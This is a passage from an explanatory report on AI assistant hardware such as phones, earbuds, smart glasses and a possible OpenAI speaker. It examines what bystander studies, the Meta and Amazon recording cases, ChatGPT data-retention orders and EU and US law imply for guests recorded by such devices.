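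### Phones, watches and earbuds that people already own

Several companies have added context to an assistant without selling a new kind of device. In August 2025 Google introduced Magic Cue on its Pixel 10 phones. It searches the messages, email and calendar on the phone and offers relevant details before the user asks. When someone calls an airline, for example, it can display their flight booking. Some reviewers found that it appeared too rarely to be very useful. That problem comes from how the software selects what to show and when, rather than from a lack of sensors.

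Google could build Magic Cue because it makes both the phone and its operating system. This supports Fadell's view that whoever controls the device has an advantage, although Google's device was a phone rather than a speaker or a pendant.

Earbuds can also supply physical context. Since September 2025, Apple's AirPods have been able to translate another person's speech, using their own microphones and the iPhone's processor. People already bought AirPods for music and calls, as they bought Meta's glasses for photos, and Apple added translation to some existing models through a software update. ChatGPT can also use the AirPods' microphones once the user starts a voice conversation.

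The closest comparison with Fadell's companion device comes from Bee. The company offered a $50 bracelet and an Apple Watch app that recorded what the watch heard until the user muted it. Apple's rules therefore did not stop a small start-up from collecting hours of conversation on Apple's own hardware, with the owner's consent. The bracelet was more practical for someone who wanted to record everything, because it could run for days on a charge, while continuous recording uses up a watch's battery. The watch would be enough for a single morning. A customer wearing one could record a plumber beside the boiler upstairs even if she had left her phone in the kitchen.

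## What studies and legal cases show about devices that record people

When Fadell told Edwards that OpenAI wants its own device "to get around all the restrictions", he meant Apple's restrictions. A speaker with its own internet connection would avoid most of them, but OpenAI would still have to obey privacy law. In surveys, people object more to being recorded by someone else's device than by their own. In several recent cases, recordings or conversations have reached people users did not expect, or have been kept longer than users expected.

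### Which rules would change

| | ChatGPT on an iPhone | A speaker made by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the microphone | iOS asks the user | OpenAI decides how to ask |
| Sign that it is recording | iOS shows an orange dot, which the app can't hide | A light or sound that OpenAI designs |
| Recording that starts by itself | iOS prevents it | OpenAI decides |
| New uses of old recordings | Apple and the law set conditions | The law and OpenAI's own policy set conditions |
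| Who can act if OpenAI breaks the rules | Apple, regulators and courts | Regulators and courts |

Apple reviews an app before anyone can download it, while regulators and courts usually act after a product has been on sale for some time. This difference matters most in the United States, where Apple's rules are sometimes stricter than the law because there is no general federal privacy law for adults.

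Apple's rules mainly protect the phone's owner. A guest can't see the orange dot that shows the microphone is on when the phone is in someone else's pocket, and iOS never asks for the guest's permission. A device designed by OpenAI could warn guests better or worse than an iPhone does.

### What owners accept

People who worry about privacy often keep using the devices that worry them. In *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had 35 volunteers install a program that monitors their home network and lists the companies each of their devices contacts. The volunteers answered questions before seeing the list and again after at least five minutes with it.

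At the start, 15 of the 35 participants disagreed that their devices served their best interests when handling personal data, and 11 agreed. Their general privacy concern averaged 5.6 out of 7, but this score did not predict whether they wanted to block any of the traffic or stop using the devices. Whether they thought the benefits outweighed the risks was a better predictor.

The same researchers gave 132 people simulated reports about their devices, and concern about data collection was the main predictor of wanting to block traffic. Concern may therefore matter more when people judge a simulated report than when they look at a device they already use and like. But the field study was small, 117 other volunteers dropped out of it before the second set of questions, and it included nobody who had been too worried to buy a device.

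*Convenience vs. Control* (2026) reports that young people in focus groups also valued voice assistants for music and convenience but worried that the devices were always listening, and were unsure how long companies kept the recordings. Some felt able to manage their privacy on a phone but not on a speaker. This would be a problem for OpenAI if it wanted customers to move their conversations from a phone to a speaker.

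*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a study in which 150 people watched videos of a wearable recorder. On some measures of privacy and social fear, they preferred a recorder triggered by speech to one that ran continuously. A speech-triggered device could still have recorded the plumber, so OpenAI might ease some of this discomfort without losing the most useful context.

### What bystanders object to

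*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in China about camera glasses. Of those, 232 owned a pair or might buy one, and 293 answered as bystanders. Both groups considered the same six scenes, including a street, a hospital, a gym and a private party.

The wearers rated recording as more reasonable than unreasonable in every scene, even the gym. Bystanders were more concerned overall, and the gap was widest at the private party, at 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. That scene is the most like being a guest in a friend's home. The two groups also disagreed about consent and sharing the recordings, with bystanders wanting more control than wearers were willing to give.

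Depending on the scene, 52% to 80% of bystanders said they would avoid the camera, and 26% to 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. Altman's discomfort with camera glasses is therefore common. But the respondents were predicting their own behavior, and many who said they would object might keep quiet to avoid embarrassing a friend. Most participants also had university degrees, and attitudes may differ in other countries.

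Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses were less concerned, but bystanders were about equally concerned however familiar they were. If the same is true of speakers, an owner who has stopped noticing the device will be a poor judge of how guests feel about it. A guest can step out of a camera's view, but has to leave or stay silent to avoid a microphone that picks up the whole room.

### Recording lights, consent signals and filters

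Meta's glasses have a small light that turns on when the camera records. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers thought such lights were sufficient. Many said the lights were too small, hard to see in bright places, easy to cover, or meaningless to people who didn't know what they signal.

Meta's AI glasses already turned off the camera if someone covered the recording light, and in July 2026 Meta announced an update that would also turn it off if someone had damaged the light, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*. Turning off the camera prevents some secret filming but does not help bystanders who don't notice the light or don't know what it means.

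A sound would be harder to miss, and 72% of bystanders and 59% of wearers in the Chinese survey wanted one. Meta argues that a shutter sound loud enough for others to hear would be impractical. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten specialists in human-computer interaction and ten users of camera glasses, and asked them to rate twelve protective measures. Some agreed with Meta, and one user called a loud voice during photography awkward.

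The group rated automatic limits higher than warnings. Their favorite was a system that turns off the camera in places such as changing rooms. The specialists gave it 6.8 out of 7 for privacy, and the users gave it 6.0. A system that asked each bystander for permission by phone also scored well for privacy, but users gave it only 2.6 for convenience. One user pointed out that he would have to contact a hundred people at a tourist site. Another measure would broadcast a notice to nearby phones, but one participant expected phone makers to block it, so it could depend on the cooperation of companies such as Apple.

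Most of this evidence is opinions about lights and signals. Measuring how many people notice a light in a real room would be more useful. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* makes the same criticism of a two-week diary study, which recorded what wearers said about bystanders but did not measure how often bystanders noticed the recording.

A light is also of little use if the device never stops recording. On a speaker that listened all day, the light would always be on, and visitors would soon ignore it. Meta is reportedly testing glasses that collect sound continuously and take a picture every few seconds so that the wearer can ask about the day later. According to the Financial Times report that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes, executives have discussed leaving the light off in this mode. Meta would not store the raw sound or pictures, and the plans could change.

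Software can also remove bystanders from a recording before it leaves the device. BystandAR, a research system for headsets, uses the wearer's gaze and voice to identify whom they are talking to and hides everyone else. In a 2023 test with 16 people, it hid about 98% of the bystander images. Battery life may limit this kind of processing on glasses, though not on a speaker plugged into the wall. A user in the Chinese interviews said her glasses could record only four ten-minute videos on a charge, and that blurring faces would reduce this further.

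The speaker could also answer simple requests itself. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) tested a home assistant that runs a small model locally and uses a cloud model through a component designed to protect personal data. Users said this made them more confident in their privacy, but their confidence does not show how much personal data the system kept in the home.

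### Where the recordings have gone

#### Reviewers of footage from Meta's glasses

When someone wearing Meta's glasses asks Meta AI to explain a letter from the bank, the glasses send a picture to Meta's servers, where a model answers. Meta may later give the picture to a contractor, who labels its contents to help improve the company's AI. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, ordinary photos and videos stay private unless the user shares them, but contractors may review what users share with Meta AI.

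In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, described seeing bank details and footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One worker thought the people in the videos would not have been recording if they had known, according to Fortune (2026).

Meta says it filters the footage to remove identifying information. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* states that nobody had anonymized the footage before the review and that workers could see faces. Both accounts could be partly right if Meta's filter runs on all the footage but misses some faces, which is roughly what plaintiffs in a US lawsuit allege. Meta ended its contract with Sama within two months, saying the company did not meet its standards. Sama told 1,108 employees they would lose their jobs. British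 and Kenyan regulators began asking questions.

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit, filed in California in March 2026, accuse Meta of advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy" while concealing the human review. According to *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026), they extended the lawsuit on 31 August to cover people who had never owned the glasses but appeared in the footage. The plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who agrees to be filmed has not agreed to let strangers abroad watch the video. Meta denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

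Many of the people who bought these glasses use them with an iPhone, so Apple's rules did not prevent the problem. Apple controls how an app gets data from the phone but has much less control over what a company does with that data on its own servers. In 2019 Apple itself apologized for letting contractors listen to Siri recordings, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental recordings, without admitting wrongdoing.

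#### Alexa recordings of children

In May 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked the company to delete them. It said Amazon had sometimes kept written transcripts even after such requests. Children speak differently from adults, so keeping the recordings could help Amazon improve Alexa's speech recognition. The company denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement bars it from improving its products with recordings that parents have asked it to delete.

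This case is a closer precedent for OpenAI than the Meta glasses case because it involves a speaker that a whole family uses. The parents were Amazon customers and could request deletion, but according to the government, those requests did not always work. A visitor would not have had an account from which to make the request.

#### Echo requests that stayed in the home

Until 28 March 2025, American owners of three Echo models could choose a setting that turned their speech into text on the device and sent Amazon the text instead of the audio. Amazon said it withdrew the setting because new AI features needed its cloud's processing power. Owners could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but the speakers sent the recordings to Amazon either way.

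Amazon said fewer than 0.03% of its customers had used the setting. This fits the finding that worried owners rarely change what they do, but it is weak evidence that they did not care. Most Echo models did not offer the setting, and many people who could have used it had probably never heard of it.

The change shows that a company can weaken a speaker's privacy protection years after selling it. Apple can do the same on the iPhone, but OpenAI can't remove Apple's protections when a user runs ChatGPT there. If OpenAI made its own speaker, it could change both the software and the rules.

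#### ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted

In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for using its articles without permission and argued that the deleted conversations might contain evidence of copying. The order applied to free users and most individual subscribers, including people unconnected to the case. OpenAI objected that complying would break its privacy promises, but a higher judge in the same court upheld the order in June.

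OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, except for accounts the newspapers had identified. The company still had to keep the data it had already set aside. In a separate dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a judge upheld the order in January 2026.

OpenAI fought the order and was open with its users about it, but for several months, pressing "delete" did not make the company erase a conversation. A similar order could apply to a record of everything said in a kitchen. Only data that OpenAI never stored would be safe from such an order, which is a strong privacy argument for processing speech on the device.

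### A guest beside a friend's speaker

Suppose a woman visits a friend who has an OpenAI speaker in his kitchen with a microphone and camera, like the one Constantin describes. She tells him that she is being treated for depression and that her employer doesn't know. Suppose also that the speaker listens all day and sends her words to OpenAI, which stores them in the friend's account. OpenAI has not said that its device will work this way. If it does, the law that applies will depend on where the friend lives.

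#### In the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person, including someone who has never used the product. It exempts purely personal or household activities, so the friend probably doesn't break it by having the speaker at home and keeping its records to himself. He could lose the exemption if he published the conversation or pointed the camera at the street. In 2014 the EU's highest court decided that the exemption did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed a public path.

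The exemption does not cover OpenAI. The company would need a legal ground for storing the guest's words, and stricter conditions apply to information about health. The guest's friend can't consent for her. OpenAI might argue that it has a legitimate interest in providing the service, but that alone is not enough for health data. The guest could also object that she had no reason to expect a company to keep a private remark.

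The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), which the EU's privacy regulators adopted in October, warns that some microphones can pick up background conversations that the wearer isn't part of. According to *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026), the regulators also expect manufacturers to meet their own duties and not leave it to wearers to warn everyone. The same reasoning would apply to a company that stores what guests say near a speaker, although a speaker is easier to notice than a pair of glasses.

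The EU may loosen its rules on AI training. EU governments support changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognize legitimate interest as a ground for training AI and remove the unconditional right to object, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). These changes were still proposals in early December 2026. Meanwhile, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position on smart glasses because of their risks to bystanders.

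#### In the United States

Federal law and the laws of most states allow one participant in a conversation to record it without telling the others. In New York, for example, a host could let his smart speaker record a guest while they talk. If he went into the garden and she phoned her doctor while the speaker was still recording, neither person on the call would have agreed to the recording. That could break the law, although a court would also have to decide whether anyone had intended to record the call.

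California and about ten other states generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent to being recorded. In California, a person can sue for $5,000 per violation if someone secretly records their confidential conversation. If a friend told a guest that a device was always listening and she kept talking, a court might decide that she had consented or could not expect privacy. A small light on the device that she never noticed would be much weaker evidence of either.

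People can sue the company that makes a recording device as well as the device's owner. *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 230-page complaint against Meta that combines wiretapping claims with the argument that the glasses are defective. The complaint came as insurers were narrowing their cover for claims about data gathering and AI, so a company such as OpenAI might have to pay more of the cost of a similar lawsuit itself.

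Laws on biometric data could apply if the speaker recognizes people. An ordinary voice recording is not usually a voiceprint, which is a set of measurements that software uses to identify a person by voice. But a shared assistant has to know who is asking about a dentist's appointment, and it could find out by comparing the voice with those of the household. Illinois requires a company to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or face scan. A person can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. The friend could sign a consent form when he set up the speaker, but his guest would not have signed one.

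In Texas only the state can sue under the equivalent law, but the sums can be much larger. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its use of facial recognition on Facebook.

#### If the guest brings a child

US law requires a company to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data from a child under 13 if its service is meant for children or it knows it is dealing with one. The friend can't give permission for his guest's eight-year-old daughter. OpenAI might argue that it couldn't have known a child was there. That argument would be harder to make if the speaker had a camera and adjusted its answers to the age of whoever was talking.

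Revised federal rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, add voiceprints to the protected data and bar companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. They let a company use a recording of a child's voice without permission to carry out a request, if it deletes the recording immediately after. This exception could cover a speaker that turns on a light for a child, but not one that stores a whole afternoon of audio to answer questions later.

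### What OpenAI's terms would mean for the guest

OpenAI has not published terms for its hardware. Under the ChatGPT terms it had published by early 2026, OpenAI keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, then normally erases it within 30 days unless the company must keep it for legal or security reasons. OpenAI stores audio and video from a voice conversation with the transcript for as long as the user keeps the transcript.

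OpenAI may train its models on the text of conversations from personal accounts, including paid ones, unless the user turns this off. It does not train on the sound or video unless the user chooses to share them. It excludes business accounts by default.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It said that advertisers would not see conversations, that advertisements would not change ChatGPT's answers, and that it would not show them next to sensitive subjects such as health. It can use people's conversations to choose which advertisements to show them, unless they turn this off. More context about users would make it easier to choose advertisements, which gives OpenAI a reason to collect it apart from improving answers.

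If OpenAI applied the same terms to the speaker, the guest's friend could delete what she had said, exclude it from training and turn off personalized advertisements, but she could not do any of this herself in his account. She could ask OpenAI to delete her data, and in the EU she would have a legal right to deletion in many cases, but she would first have to know that the data existed. The assistant might also mention her depression to someone else in the household, since models have often revealed stored facts to the wrong people in experiments.

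### The case for letting OpenAI set the rules

Adults can reasonably decide to share their own data with a company they trust. The owners in the study by Khatun and colleagues mostly weighed the benefits of their devices against the risks, and some people have much more to gain than others. The EDPB notes that smart glasses can describe the surroundings to people with disabilities and warn them of hazards. A speaker that told an owner with a poor memory where she had put her medicine could be just as valuable. Apple's limits on background recording prevent her from choosing that kind of help on an iPhone, however well she understands the risks.

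OpenAI could also use its control of the hardware to protect people's privacy. A speaker could have a switch that physically disconnects the microphone, a shutter over the camera and a guest mode that anyone in the room could turn on by voice. The speaker could convert speech to text itself, delete the audio and send OpenAI only the information needed to answer a question. An iPhone app can do some of this, but it can't add a switch or a shutter to the phone.

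To protect the guest, the speaker would have to leave out what she said as well as discard the sound, because a written record that she has depression is as revealing as a recording. To leave out her words automatically, it would probably have to recognize that her voice did not belong to the household, which could involve collecting a voiceprint. It might avoid storing one by comparing voices on the device and immediately deleting the measurements, but in Illinois even collecting one briefly could lead to a lawsuit.

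A filter that removed everything guests said would also remove much of the context that makes the device useful. The plumber was a bystander too, and his instruction to keep the hot water off was what his customer wanted to remember. She could ask him at the door for permission to record him, and most plumbers would probably agree. But if she then had to start the recording herself, she could do that with the iPhone she already owns.
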